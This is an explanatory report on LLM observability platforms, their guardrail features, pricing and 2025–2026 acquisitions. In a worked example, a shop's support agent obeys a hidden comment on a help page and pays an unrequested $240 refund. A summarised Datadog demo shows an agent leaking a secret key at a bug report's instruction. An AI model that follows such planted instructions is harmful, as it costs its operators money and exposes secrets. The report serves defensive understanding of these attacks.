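# How the LLM observability market shapes the safety tools developers adopt

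## What LLM observability platforms do and which safety features they include

LLM observability platforms record and display what happens inside an application built on a large language model (LLM), including its calls to the model, the tools it uses, the cost of each step, delays and errors. Developers use these platforms to find faults, track spending and compare versions of an application. Langfuse, LangSmith and Arize Phoenix are specialist platforms. Datadog, a company that monitors servers and websites, also sells one.

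Many of the platforms also include safety features that mask personal data, look for text that tries to hijack the model, or block harmful requests. They bundle these features with tracing and cost tracking, so a developer who only wanted to know why a model bill doubled may also get a tool for detecting attacks.

"Safety" in this setting means application-level checks that a developer puts around a model, usually one that another company trained. These features don't change the model itself, so they are distinct from training a model to behave well.

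### Failures without an error code

Ordinary monitoring looks for signs that a program has broken. A web server attaches a status code to each response, with 200 for success and 500 or above for a server error. Monitoring tools count the codes, time the responses and alert an engineer when the numbers look wrong. This catches crashes, but it misses a language model promising a customer a discount the shop does not offer, because the reply is well formed, arrives on time and has status 200.

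Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, call such failures silent, and those that set off alarms loud. They found a silent one while stress-testing a gateway, which is a server between an application and its model providers that can log, route, limit and filter every call. Two processes handling the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the second copy overwrote the first. Turns disappeared and the replies got worse, but every request still returned HTTP 200. Only a separate test of the conversations' content revealed the fault. Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe gateway failures are silent, but they base this broad claim on a catalogue of only five faults, two of them silent.

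*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides a longer record from a single system, a personal-assistant agent with 4,286 automated tests. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator showed no problem. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures. In one case, an error page got into stored data, and the model turned it into an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The user received this analysis as a routine digest.

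Wu chose incidents because they were silent, so the study cannot show how common such incidents are. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a rough indication, with 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs of seven agent frameworks, all on security datasets.

### One request, step by step

LLM observability platforms record the steps between a question and its answer. For example, a shop's support agent might be a language model with tools, which are functions in the shop's software that the model can ask the application to run. A customer asks how late a parcel has to be before the shop counts it as lost, and the agent searches the shop's help pages. Someone hoping for free goods has planted a comment at the bottom of one page, in white type on a white background. It tells support agents to refund the customer's latest order in full before answering. The model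 follows the comment and asks for the refund tool. The application runs the tool, which refunds $240, and the agent replies that a parcel counts as lost after ten working days.

This is a prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. It is indirect because it arrives in a retrieved document, and the customer's own message is harmless.

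The platform stores the episode as a trace, the full record of one request. A trace consists of spans, each the record of one step, such as a model call or a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, part of the documentation of an open standard for such records, explains how they fit together. Every span has a start time, an end time and the identifier of its trace. Every span except the first also includes the identifier of its parent span, so software can draw the request as a tree. The figures below are invented but ordinary, and assume a model that costs $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $10 per million written.

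| Span | What happens | Tokens in / out | Cost | Delay | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run (parent of the rest) | The whole request | 4,750 / 220 | $0.0117 | 4.0 s | none |
| Model call 1 | Asks for a search of the help pages | 600 / 40 | $0.0016 | 0.8 s | none |
| Retrieval | Returns the page with the planted comment | – | – | 0.2 s | none |
| Model call 2 | Asks for a $240 refund | 2,000 / 60 | $0.0046 | 1.1 s | none |
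| Tool call | Pays the refund | – | – | 0.4 s | none |
| Model call 3 | Writes the reply | 2,150 / 120 | $0.0055 | 1.5 s | none |

The error column shows no errors. A span in OpenTelemetry has the status "Unset" unless something changes it, and Unset means that the step finished without an error, as the refund did. The cost column adds up to 1.2 cents because it prices only tokens. The $240 appears only among the arguments that the model passed to the refund tool.

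OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording message text, retrieved documents and tool arguments opt-in, because this content is often large and may be sensitive. If a team follows the standard without opting in, it might have a record that a refund tool ran, for example, but not of how much the tool refunded or what prompted it.

This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, describe a medical scheduling agent whose user wants to move an appointment but keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old slot first and then finds no new one, yet every tool call can return a success code. The fault is in the order of the steps, so a person or program has to read the steps to find it. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) makes the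 same criticism of the whole category, arguing that an operator can see status 200 in ordinary monitoring and a 256-token response in LangSmith and still not know whether the agent's behaviour is reliable.

Fuller records help, but Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide enough evidence. Permissions are one of the items they look for in a log. Without them, nobody reading the refund trace can tell whether the agent had authority to pay out $240.

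### Checking after the request and during it

Redaction replaces personal data, such as a name or card number, with a placeholder, either before the text reaches the model or before the platform stores it. Redacting before storage matters because a platform that keeps full conversations is one more place they can leak from. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* warn that recorded messages are likely to include personal data. In the shop's case, redaction would keep the customer's address out of the trace. It would not remove the planted comment, which contains no personal data, so the refund would still go out.

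An evaluation is a scored check of an output. Developers run offline evaluations on a test set before release and online evaluations on live traffic. Simple code can score some things, such as whether a reply includes an order number. For anything that takes judgement, teams can use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. A minute after the refund, a judge could read the trace and give the agent a low score for doing something the customer never asked for, but the payment would already have happened. The shop could then delete the comment, look for similar refunds and perhaps recover some money. An offline evaluation could have prevented the refund, but only if somebody had put a planted instruction in the test set and fixed the agent when it failed.

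A judge can easily catch a $240 refund that nobody requested, but it has much less evidence in other cases. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports tests with tools that returned a wrong number and status 200. Unguarded agents gave wrong answers 74% of the time, and adding only a judge still left about 70% wrong, even when the judge had the power to block. Withholding the suspect number from the agent cut wrong answers to 1.7%, though the agent then gave no answer where it would have given a wrong one. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), the sequel to Wu's study, describes an automatic observer for the same personal assistant. During development, the observer produced ten silent failures, including two in which it confidently but wrongly reported a fault in a mechanism it was guarding.

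A guardrail is a check that runs during a request and can block or change it. Microsoft's Foundry documentation lists four points at which a guardrail can act on an agent: the user's input, a proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output.

The input is a polite question about a parcel, so an input check correctly passes it. The help page comes back as a tool response, and a check at that point could detect the planted comment and drop the page before the model reads it. If that check misses the comment, a check on the proposed tool call could still catch the attack. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* does this by comparing each proposed call with the user's goal before the call runs. A refund does not match a question about delivery times, but the mismatch would have been much harder to detect if the customer had asked for a refund on some other item. A check on the final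 output comes too late to stop the refund. It could block the reply, but the customer would then have no answer and the shop would still have lost $240.

Two of the four checks could have stopped the refund, the one on the retrieved page and the one on the refund call. A person could also have stopped it if the developer had used a setting described in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, which pauses the run until somebody approves a sensitive tool call. The same guide recommends putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect, because checks on the agent's input and output do not cover every tool call.

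*Securing AI agents*, by Yuki Matsuzaki of Datadog, demonstrates a very similar attack. A user asks an agent to summarise a bug report, and the report contains instructions to fetch a secret key and include it in the reply. Datadog's AI Guard made six checks. It passed the user's request and the call to fetch the report, but flagged the report's text, the call to fetch the key, the key itself and the final answer. Each check took between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds, and together they took more than ten. At that pace, six checks would lengthen the shop's four-second request to about fourteen seconds.

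Matsuzaki had turned blocking off to watch the attack unfold, so the key leaked despite four correct alarms. In this setting, called monitor-only mode, a guardrail reports what it would have blocked but lets the request through. The demonstration is good evidence that detecting an attack and stopping it are separate settings, though a vendor's test of one simple attack is poor evidence about detection rates.

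A guardrail with blocking turned on can still let the refund through. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that an input check running in parallel with the model may trigger after a tool has already run. A guardrail may also fail open, which means it lets requests through unchecked when a check is overloaded or broken. In OpenAI's guardrails library, a request continues by default (that is, unless the developer changes the setting) when a check fails to run.

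A guardrail can run inside the application or at a gateway, and its location also affects which calls it can check. TrueFoundry sells a gateway that can run checks before and after each model call and tool call that passes through it. If the shop's application runs the refund tool directly, only the model's request for the tool passes through the gateway, not the call itself.

Wang, Pei and colleagues compared checking an agent during its run with checking it afterward, using 32 small tasks, such as order processing, run three times each. In 72 of the 96 runs they planted a mistake, for instance making the agent pick the wrong order. Every update left an audit record that later corrections could not erase. When repair began only after the run had ended, the final result was right 99% of the time, but the share of runs free of unsafe operations was 50%, the same as with no intervention. When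 a detector monitored the run and interrupted it, that share rose to 87.5%.

The detector caught all 72 planted mistakes and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean runs. It would likely do worse on live traffic, so the 87.5% figure is probably too high. The 50% figure is more reliable. Better repair would not have changed it, because repair cannot undo an irreversible action.

### What the safety features cover

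Most platforms list many of the same risks. Langfuse's *LLM Security & Guardrails* names prompt injection, leakage of personal data and harmful prompts. Datadog lists prompt injection, unsafe tool calls and jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to break its own rules. These risks correspond to four common safety features: protection of personal data, detection of prompt injection (often with jailbreaking), filtering of harmful content such as violence or self-harm, and checks on tool calls.

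A platform that advertises protection against a risk does not always provide that protection itself. In Langfuse's *Example*, a tutorial notebook on security monitoring, the developer installs a separate library, LLM Guard, to check requests as they run, then uses Langfuse to score how well the library did. Scanners also differ in what they catch, and in a Langfuse video one misses a role-play jailbreak that a rival product blocks. ClickHouse, the database company that owns Langfuse, says guardrails reduce the risk of prompt injection but do not eliminate it.

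Many failures fall outside all four features. An answer can be wrong, like the miscounted numbers above, without being harmful in any way that a content filter tests for. An agent can also misjudge an ordinary case, as in Wang, Pei and colleagues' example of an expenses agent that classes a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. There is no attacker, no personal data leaks, and the agent makes that kind of tool call every day.

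Permissions are another gap. The shop's agent could pay out $240 without approval, and a $20 limit in the payment system would have prevented the loss without any detection. A platform also can't check steps that nobody has connected to it.

### What "adopted" means

People who say that developers have adopted guardrails can mean at least five things. The refund comes out differently at each.

| Stage | What is true of the check | What happens to the $240 |
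|---|---|---|
| Available | Some product on the market offers it | Paid out |
| Owned | The shop's plan or software already includes it | Paid out |
| Switched on | It runs on live requests and reports what it finds | Paid out, with an alert |
| Blocking | It can stop or change a request | Kept, if the check recognises the attack |
| Acted on | Staff investigate its reports and fix the cause | Kept next time, because the comment is gone and the tool has a limit |

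A vendor that counts the customers whose plan includes a guardrail will include those who have never turned it on. A survey that asks developers whether they "use" guardrails will get a yes from teams that only monitor as well as teams that block, and possibly from a few developers who have seen the feature but never used it. Both numbers can be accurate, but neither measures the share of applications in which a planted comment fails to move money. Each further level of adoption also has different requirements and drawbacks. Having the feature may cost nothing extra, while turning it on takes an engineer's time and adds delay. Blocking turns away some legitimate customers by mistake, and acting on reports requires staff to read them.

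Later stages are not always safer than earlier ones. A team in monitor-only mode that reads its alerts every morning may be safer than one that blocks and never reviews what it blocked. But a feature that stays at "owned" protects nobody, and ownership is the only stage that a bundle delivers by itself. Does bundling also help move safety features past that stage?

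## Who sells the platforms and how they make money

How the market shapes the adoption of safety tools depends partly on what a vendor earns when a customer turns one on. A vendor that charges for every check makes money from a guardrail only while it runs, so its sales team has a reason to follow up with customers who bought it and left it off. If the guardrail comes free with a plan, each check uses the vendor's computing time and brings in no extra revenue. The vendor's other business also matters, because many of the companies that now own these platforms make most of their money elsewhere.

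### The sellers

Specialist platforms such as Langfuse, LangSmith and Arize Phoenix were built for the developer of a single application. Their core products are tracing and evaluation. The first user is usually an engineer trying to find a fault, who can start on a free version without asking for a budget.

General monitoring companies such as Datadog and Dynatrace already recorded activity on large companies' servers, databases and networks, and now they record model calls too. Their contracts often cover many products, so a customer can add LLM observability to an existing contract.

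Gateway companies such as TrueFoundry and Portkey sell tools for controlling traffic, including spending limits and access rules. Their products already block calls that exceed a budget, so they can easily add rules that block calls for other reasons.

Cloud and data companies earn most of their money from the computing and storage that customers use. Microsoft, for example, offers guardrails inside Foundry, its service for building AI applications, and ClickHouse sells a database. Such companies can benefit from giving away an observability tool if the traces are stored on their machines.

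Security companies sell instead to the head of security, who cares more about attacks and audits than about slow replies. Several entered the market in 2025 by buying companies that sold protection for AI applications: Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and CrowdStrike bought Pangea. Protect AI maintained LLM Guard, the free scanner in Langfuse's security tutorial, so a developer who follows that tutorial uses a database company's tracing tool with a security company's scanner.

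Model developers joined the list late. OpenAI publishes its own guardrails library, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have taken over teams that built evaluation tools.

### Who bought whom

Nine deals from 2025 and 2026 moved well-known tools into larger companies.

| Company | What it made | Buyer | Buyer's main business | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases | Records of model training, later also traces | CoreWeave | Renting out computers for AI | 2025 |
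| Humanloop | Prompt management and evaluation | Anthropic | Language models | 2025 |
| Langfuse | Open-source tracing and evaluation | ClickHouse | Databases | 2026 |
| Helicone | Gateway with request logs | Mintlify | Software for writing documentation | 2026 |
| Promptfoo | Evaluations and simulated attacks | OpenAI | Language models | 2026 |
| Traceloop | Tracing built on OpenTelemetry | ServiceNow | Workflow software for large companies | 2026 |
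| Galileo | Evaluation and guardrails | Cisco | Networking and security | 2026 |
| Portkey | Gateway | Palo Alto Networks | Security | 2026 |
| Arize | Tracing and evaluation | Dynatrace | General monitoring | 2026 |

Of the nine buyers, only Dynatrace makes most of its money from monitoring. The other eight added LLM observability to some other business. ClickHouse bought Langfuse, which already stored its traces in a ClickHouse database, so heavy use of Langfuse also demonstrated what ClickHouse could do. Anthropic's deal was mostly a way to hire Humanloop's team. Humanloop's product closed, and its customers had to find another platform.

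The sale of Arize to Dynatrace is the largest of these deals for which the buyer published a price on its own website. Dynatrace (2026) announced on 13 August that it would pay $915 million, about $815 million in cash and the rest in share awards for Arize employees. Daws (2026) reported in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability* that the purchase was complete by early October.

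Dynatrace gives two reasons for its $915 million purchase of Arize. The first is that AI engineers test their agents in one set of tools while the people who run the servers work in another, so neither group can see everything between the prompt and the hardware that might have caused a wrong answer. The second is that developers increasingly choose the AI tools, and Arize's standing among them gives Dynatrace a way to sell its other products. Dynatrace expects the whole category to pass $10 billion by 2030, but it has an incentive to estimate high because the forecast helps justify the purchase.

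The announcement covers hallucinations, output quality, reliability and cost, but does not mention prompt injection, redaction or blocking. Dynatrace did not make these features part of its case to investors, though Arize may have them and Dynatrace may still support them.

In explaining the deal, Dynatrace also cites its own survey of 919 people leading work on AI agents. Of these, 51% named the technical difficulty of overseeing large numbers of agents as a main obstacle to putting them into live use, and 45% had no clear rules for when an agent may act alone. Dynatrace can sell a product for the first problem. The second is closer to what cost the shop its $240, and software can't help with it until the shop decides how large a refund an agent may make.

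OpenAI, which bought Promptfoo, also makes models that Promptfoo tests. A developer comparing OpenAI's models with a rival's might reasonably wonder whether the tests will stay even-handed. Promptfoo's code is open source, so outsiders can at least read and run the tests, and OpenAI would be embarrassed if they found a biased one.

### LangChain stays independent

LangChain, the company behind LangSmith, raised money instead of selling itself. On 13 November 2026 it announced a $300 million round led by CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The round valued LangChain at $3 billion, up from $1.25 billion in October 2025. MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026) puts the company's total disclosed funding at $460 million.

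LangChain started with a free tool and then added services it could charge for, each taking over another part of its users' work. Harrison Chase released the original LangChain package, which connects language models to data and tools, in October 2022. LangSmith, which helps the same developers trace faults, entered a closed test in July 2023 and went on general sale in February 2024. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that in August 2026 the company added a service that runs the underlying infrastructure for its customers' agents.

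Nexithon Technologies' *LangChain Raised $300M at a $3B Valuation* (2026), an investment newsletter, describes LangChain's free framework as a funnel for LangSmith, its paid platform, and reports 350 million downloads of the framework a month. More than 7,000 organisations use LangSmith, according to EconoTimes' *LangChain Secures $300 Million Series C at $3 Billion Valuation* (2026). The gap suggests that most use of the framework never leads to use of the platform, though the two numbers are not comparable because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

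LangChain does not disclose its revenue, but its valuation gives a rough idea of what investors expect. If the $3 billion valuation were 20 times annual revenue, a generous multiple, LangChain would need $150 million a year, or about $21,000 from each of 7,000 organisations. If some of them use LangSmith free, the rest would have to pay more. Even $21,000 is more than a small team would normally spend on finding bugs, so LangChain has to sell to large companies, sell each customer more, or both.

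Model vendors could make this harder. Nexithon Technologies points out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft all ship their own tools for running agents, and questions whether LangSmith can keep charging or will become a feature of someone else's platform. The newsletter is an opinion piece, but the concern is sensible. In *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*, Dina (2026) quotes Chase's pitch that "the agent's behavior is the hard part to control". If customers agree, LangChain can sell control even when the tools for building agents are free.

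### What the bill counts

Suppose the shop's support agent grows to 1 million requests a day, each with the six spans in the trace above. The platform then receives 6 million spans a day. At an invented price of $100 per million spans, the shop pays $600 a day for tracing, compared with $11,700 for the model calls.

Vendors can measure use in other ways, and each measure creates slightly different incentives. A charge per trace covers the whole request, whether it has six spans or sixty. A charge by data volume makes long documents expensive to record. A retention charge rises the longer the platform keeps each record. If keeping spans for a year instead of a month adds $50 per million spans, the shop pays another $300 a day to keep records of last winter's refunds available.

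Guardrails can also raise the bill. In the Datadog demonstration, one short task involved six checks. If the shop ran six checks on each request and the platform billed each one as a span, the number of spans would rise from 6 million to 12 million a day and the tracing charge would double to $1,200, before any charge for the checks themselves. A vendor that didn't bill for guardrail spans would remove a small reason not to use guardrails.

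The shop can lower its bill by recording fewer traces. If it keeps one in 20, the original $600 falls to $30. A guardrail can still check every request, whether or not the platform stores the trace. But staff who investigate an alert may find no trace of the request that triggered it, which makes the cause harder to fix.

Some platforms also charge per seat, meaning for each person with an account. This is mostly harmless for safety, but it gives teams a reason to limit who reads a safety feature's reports, and the feature reaches the "acted on" stage only when somebody reads them. For example, a team might not pay for an account for the customer service worker who would recognise a strange refund.

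### Free software and paid plans

Several specialist vendors give away a version of their platform. A developer can run Langfuse or Arize Phoenix on a private server and pay the vendor nothing, however many spans the application produces, but still has to pay for the servers and an engineer to maintain them. These users may become paying customers when they tire of running a database or when their employer wants a support contract.

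The paid plans then have to offer something the free version lacks. For these plans, vendors commonly reserve controls that matter to large organisations, such as sign-in through the company's own accounts and a log of who looked at what. A developer working alone has little need for such controls. Safety features don't follow this pattern neatly and can appear in very different parts of a price list.

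| Where the feature sits | Example | What the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Free code that runs in the application | LLM Guard, OpenAI's guardrails library | No licence fee, but computing, any model calls and an engineer's time |
| The tracing and evaluation product | An LLM judge scoring live traffic | Usage charges and the judge's tokens |
| A separate product from the same vendor | Datadog's AI Guard | A further product on the contract |
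| A plan for large organisations | Audit logs, company sign-in | A higher plan |

Datadog's *FQ2 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026) list AI Guard, a guardrail, and Agent Observability, the company's tracing product for agents, as separate parts of one range. Customers who buy the tracing product don't automatically get the guardrail, so Datadog has to sell it to them separately.

Developers can install free code such as LLM Guard without asking permission, but unlike a paid product, it comes with no account manager to follow up if it isn't running.

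### Selling the next product

Datadog's accounts show how much money is in cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. The company had about 33,400 customers at the end of June 2026. The shares below come from its August call and its *FQ4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026).

| Share of customers using | End of 2024 | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more products | 50% | 52% | 55% | 58% |
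| Six or more | 26% | 29% | 33% | 37% |
| Ten or more | 6% | 7% | 9% | 13% |

The share of Datadog customers with ten or more products doubled in 18 months. About 70% of the company's revenue growth in the second quarter came from existing customers. Its net revenue retention was in the low 120s, meaning that customers who as a group spent $100 a year earlier now spend a little over $120, after subtracting those who left or cut back.

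By the third quarter, Datadog's quarterly revenue had reached $1.20 billion, up 35% from a year earlier. The company's release, reproduced in Earnings Whispers' *Datadog Beat Expectations, Guides In-line* (2026), lists its dependence on existing customers buying more products as a business risk. Datadog needs to keep adding products to sell, and in 2026 AI Guard is one of them.

These percentages cover all of Datadog's products, most of which have nothing to do with language models, so a customer with ten products may not have AI Guard. The figures are good evidence that Datadog can persuade customers to add products, but they don't show whether those products are guardrails. Security products as a whole do seem to sell well. Barchart's *DDOG Q3 Deep Dive* reports that Datadog's recurring security revenue was growing at around 55% a year in the third quarter of 2025. Growth picked up most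 in Cloud SIEM, a threat-detection product, and Flex Logs, a log-storage service, neither of which is a guardrail for language models. Management attributed the gains to more mature products and better selling, including through partner companies.

Two Datadog contracts described on the August call show that data protection and security can help win a customer or be added after the customer has bought monitoring. A large American health insurer wanted to protect personal data across dozens of business units, and Datadog says its handling of such data helped it beat competitors. The insurer is expanding to 19 products. A South American bank bought 11 products to fix outages that its customers were reporting by phone, and is now adopting some of Datadog's security tools and evaluating others.

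Both are very large customers, and customers of that size typically bring in most of the money. At Datadog, the roughly 4,720 customers paying $100,000 a year or more were 14% of all customers and brought in about 91% of recurring revenue. A vendor that depends on large accounts will probably build what a bank's security department asks for before what a three-person startup needs.

### What it costs to judge a million requests

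Evaluations with an LLM judge cost extra because the model provider charges for the tokens the judge reads. Suppose an application handles 1 million requests a day and the judge reads 1,500 tokens for each. At an illustrative price of $0.20 per million tokens, judging every request costs $300 a day, or about $110,000 a year. Judging a random 5% of requests costs $15 a day, or about $5,500 a year, but any given bad response then has only a 1 in 20 chance of being checked.

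The cost of evaluation depends heavily on the judge model's price. At the $2 per million tokens assumed for the shop's own model, processing all traffic costs $3,000 a day and processing the sample costs $150. The judge's explanations, at 50 tokens per request and $10 per million tokens, add $500 a day for all traffic or $25 for the sample.

| | Judge at $0.20 per million tokens read | Judge at $2 read, $10 written |
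|---|---|---|
| All 1 million requests | $300 a day | $3,500 a day |
| 5% sample | $15 a day | $175 a day |
| All traffic, compared with the shop's $11,700 model bill | about 3% | about 30% |

Few managers would argue over 3%. At 30% somebody will ask what the judge has caught lately.

The 1,500 tokens are also an assumption, and a low one for the shop. The agent's last model call took in 2,150 tokens, including the page with the planted comment, and the reply added 120. A judge that reads all of it needs 2,270 tokens per request, which raises the cheaper bill from $300 to $454. The shop could save money by showing the judge only the question and the final answer, but both look ordinary, and the evidence is in the text the judge wouldn't see.

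Platforms also differ in who pays the model provider. On some, the developer connects an account with a model provider and pays for the tokens directly. On others, the vendor runs the judge and charges per evaluation. At an invented price of $1 per thousand evaluations, the shop would pay $1,000 a day for judging that costs the vendor $300. If the model's price then fell by 90%, the vendor's cost would drop to $30, but the shop would still pay $1,000 until the vendor chose to lower its price or a rival forced it to. A developer who can connect a cheaper model directly would save money right away.

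### What the vendor gains from more logging

Under usage pricing, a vendor earns more when its customers record more data. Datadog, for example, names usage growth from existing customers as a source of revenue in its results. The results also show that customers have some power, since Datadog's largest customer renewed a contract worth at least $100 million but still cut its usage. Datadog included the drop in its forecast.

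It is less clear that this makes vendors careless with personal data. Redaction doesn't change the number of spans, so a vendor that charges per span loses no revenue when a customer masks every address, and one that charges by data volume loses revenue on only a few bytes. Revenue and privacy conflict more sharply over retention, because keeping old conversations earns the vendor more but also increases the amount of data a thief could steal.

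Reputation limits this to some extent. An observability company that leaked its customers' conversations would have trouble selling anything afterwards, and Datadog lists a security breach among its business risks. Competition has also begun to weaken the link between data and revenue. In June 2026 Datadog introduced a form of custom metrics whose cost does not rise with the level of detail. It also lets customers keep logs within their own infrastructure while using its software to search them. Datadog presumably made these changes because customers with very large bills had alternatives, such as running a free platform on a private server.

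More logging can also help safety. Wang, Sun and colleagues complained that agent logs often contain too little evidence. If a vendor encourages the shop to record tool arguments, the vendor will earn more under volume pricing, and the logs will include the $240.

### What the vendor loses from a wrong block or a missed attack

When a guardrail blocks a legitimate customer, the customer complains, and the shop's engineer looks up the request and sees which guardrail blocked it. The shop may never notice an attack that the guardrail misses, even though it loses $240. Even if the shop notices, the vendor doesn't normally repay the money and still bills for the trace.

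Invented numbers show how this could affect how sensitive a vendor makes a guardrail. Suppose a missed attack costs the shop $240 and a wrong block costs it $4 in staff time. The shop should then accept up to 60 wrong blocks to stop one more attack. Suppose also that each wrong block costs the vendor $1 in support and annoyance. A missed attack costs the vendor $200 in support and lost goodwill, but only if the shop discovers the attack and blames the guardrail, which happens one time in 20. A missed attack therefore costs the vendor $10 on average, so the vendor gains from a stricter setting only up to 10 wrong blocks for each additional attack stopped. A stricter setting that produces 30 would benefit the shop but not the vendor.

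The argument depends heavily on that one in 20. If half of all misses came to light, the average cost to the vendor would be $100, and it would accept 100 wrong blocks per attack, more than the shop wants. Security companies may be closer to this higher rate, because they explicitly sell protection, researchers like to publish ways around it, and a public failure reaches every prospective customer at once. A company that sells mainly tracing has less to lose from a missed injection and more to lose from breaking a customer's application. So an observability vendor might set the same check more leniently than a security vendor would, though a customer who can change the setting doesn't have to accept either vendor's choice.

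A vendor can compete by advertising the attacks that a rival's guardrail missed, or by advertising fewer false alarms and shorter delays. A developer can measure false alarms and delays in an afternoon on ordinary traffic, but measuring missed attacks requires a good collection of attacks.

### What the vendor gains from running the check

A vendor that charges per check wants the guardrail running on as many requests as possible. Datadog's AI Guard Agent Discovery serves both that interest and the customer's safety. It searches for a customer's agents, including ones the security team didn't know about, and shows which have protection. This gives Datadog a list of sales leads, and it may also give the security team the first complete list of agents that anyone in the company has seen.

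A vendor has less reason to promote a guardrail included in a flat fee, since each check adds cost but no revenue. Falling model prices reduce that cost. If a check costs the vendor a hundredth of a cent, 1 million checks a day cost $100. At a thousandth of a cent, they cost $10, and the vendor may include the feature just to match a competitor. Datadog describes a similar effect in a related product, where its Scout model investigates faults at a fraction of the cost of a frontier model. The company's third-quarter release, as reproduced by Earnings Whispers, links the saving to earlier and more frequent investigations.

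Under either pricing model, the vendor earns no more when a check blocks something. A customer pays the same for a guardrail that only monitors as for one that stops a refund, and the monitor-only guardrail produces fewer complaints. A vendor can still profit indirectly from blocking by showing a customer at renewal how many attacks it stopped. But it can also make a good case with the number of attacks it detected, and detection alone doesn't turn away paying customers.

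## The view that bundling spreads safety tools

Supporters of bundling argue that it protects many applications that would otherwise have no guardrail, because most teams would never buy a separate safety product but will use one that comes with a tool they already have. A tracing platform already receives an application's model calls and tool calls, so a developer can add a guardrail by changing a few settings. When the guardrail flags something, an engineer can open the trace and see where it came from. Records that a company collects for debugging can also reveal AI systems that its security team didn't know about.

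The fullest arguments that bundling spreads safety tools come from companies that sell the bundles. In *Protect agentic AI applications with Datadog AI Guard*, Bordeau, Mola and colleagues tell Datadog's existing customers that they can turn on the guardrail without new infrastructure. Datadog keeps expanding the range of products around AI Guard. On 30 November 2026, it presented AI Guard together with tools for overseeing agents, routing model calls and tracking AI costs, according to EconoTimes' *Datadog Expands Bits AI, Adds AI Control Plane as Shares Rise 3.22%*.

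Cisco has a similar plan for Galileo. In *Splunk Observability + Galileo*, Lin promises to build Galileo's evaluations and guardrails into Splunk, Cisco's monitoring product. Cisco also mentioned guardrails when it announced its purchase of Galileo, whereas Dynatrace did not when it bought Arize.

### Teams that would not buy a guardrail

Some support for this view comes from people who don't sell these tools. Steve Koelpin, who runs AI observability work at a very large American company, said in TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability* that companies already have too many dashboards. In Koelpin's view, the acquisitions that work are "the ones that disappear into the platform". Varun Raj, a consultant in the same article, adds that no single department owns all of AI observability. Platform engineers run the tools, security staff step in where they see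 a risk, and a governance group writes the policy. A separate guardrail therefore has three possible buyers, each of whom can reasonably think that buying it is another group's job.

Grafana Labs (2026) surveyed 1,363 engineers and technology leaders, recruited online and at industry events. APMdigest's *Observability at a Crossroads* reports that 38% of them named complexity and overhead as their biggest worry about observability, and 77% said that centralising it had saved time or money. Grafana Labs sells a centralised platform, and neither figure measures willingness to buy a guardrail. The figures make it plausible that bundling spreads safety tools among teams that are already tired of managing many tools. This is less plausible for banks and insurers, since Check Point and Palo Alto Networks have bought guardrail companies, which suggests that some customers want a separate product.

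### How a bundle changes who owns a guardrail

*Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* (Adams and Yellen, 1976) is the classic economic treatment of how a bundle can reach buyers who wouldn't buy one of its products separately. Its model has one seller and two products. Each buyer wants at most one of each product, can't resell them, and values the pair at the sum of their separate values. An example with two teams as buyers is enough to show the effect.

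| Most the team would pay | Tracing | Guardrails | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Team B | 60 | 50 | 110 |

Suppose the vendor sells the products separately. If it prices tracing at 60, both teams buy it and the vendor earns 120, more than the 100 it would earn by selling only to A at 100. If it prices guardrails at 50, only B buys them and the vendor earns 50, while a price of 10 would earn only 20 from both teams. The vendor therefore charges 60 for tracing and 50 for guardrails, earning 170, and only B gets guardrails. If the vendor instead sells the products only as a bundle, at 110, both teams buy it, so revenue rises to 220 and A gets guardrails too.

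The bundle leaves A worse off. Under separate prices, A paid 60 for tracing that it valued at 100, a benefit of 40. In the bundle, A pays exactly what the two products are worth to it, so it keeps no benefit. Of the extra 50 that the vendor collects, 40 is the benefit A used to keep and 10 is new value from the guardrails. Schmalensee (1981), in *Commodity Bundling*, reached a similar result for buyers whose valuations follow a bell curve. Selling only the bundle apparently always leaves them worse off than selling the products separately.

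The example also depends on A and B wanting different things. If A valued guardrails at 50 and B at 10, A would pay 150 for the pair and B only 70. The vendor's best bundle price would be 150, which only A would pay, so the bundle would bring in less than the 170 from separate sales. B would then have neither product. Large companies with sensitive data may well value both products more than a startup does, and in that case a vendor earns more by selling guardrails separately, as Datadog does.

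*Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1996 draft, published 1999) extended the theory to large bundles of digital products that cost almost nothing to copy. Suppose each buyer's value for each product is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller of one product earns the most by charging 0.5. Half the buyers pay it, so revenue is 0.25 per potential buyer.

In a bundle of *n* such products, a buyer who dislikes some will probably like others. If the values are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the average value per product has standard deviation σ/√*n*. For 100 products it falls from 0.29 to 0.029, so almost everyone values the bundle at close to 50. A seller who charges 44 for it will sell to about 98% of buyers and earn about 43 per potential buyer, compared with 25 from selling the products separately. An observability platform has far fewer than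 100 independent products, but the same effect gives a vendor a reason to keep adding features.

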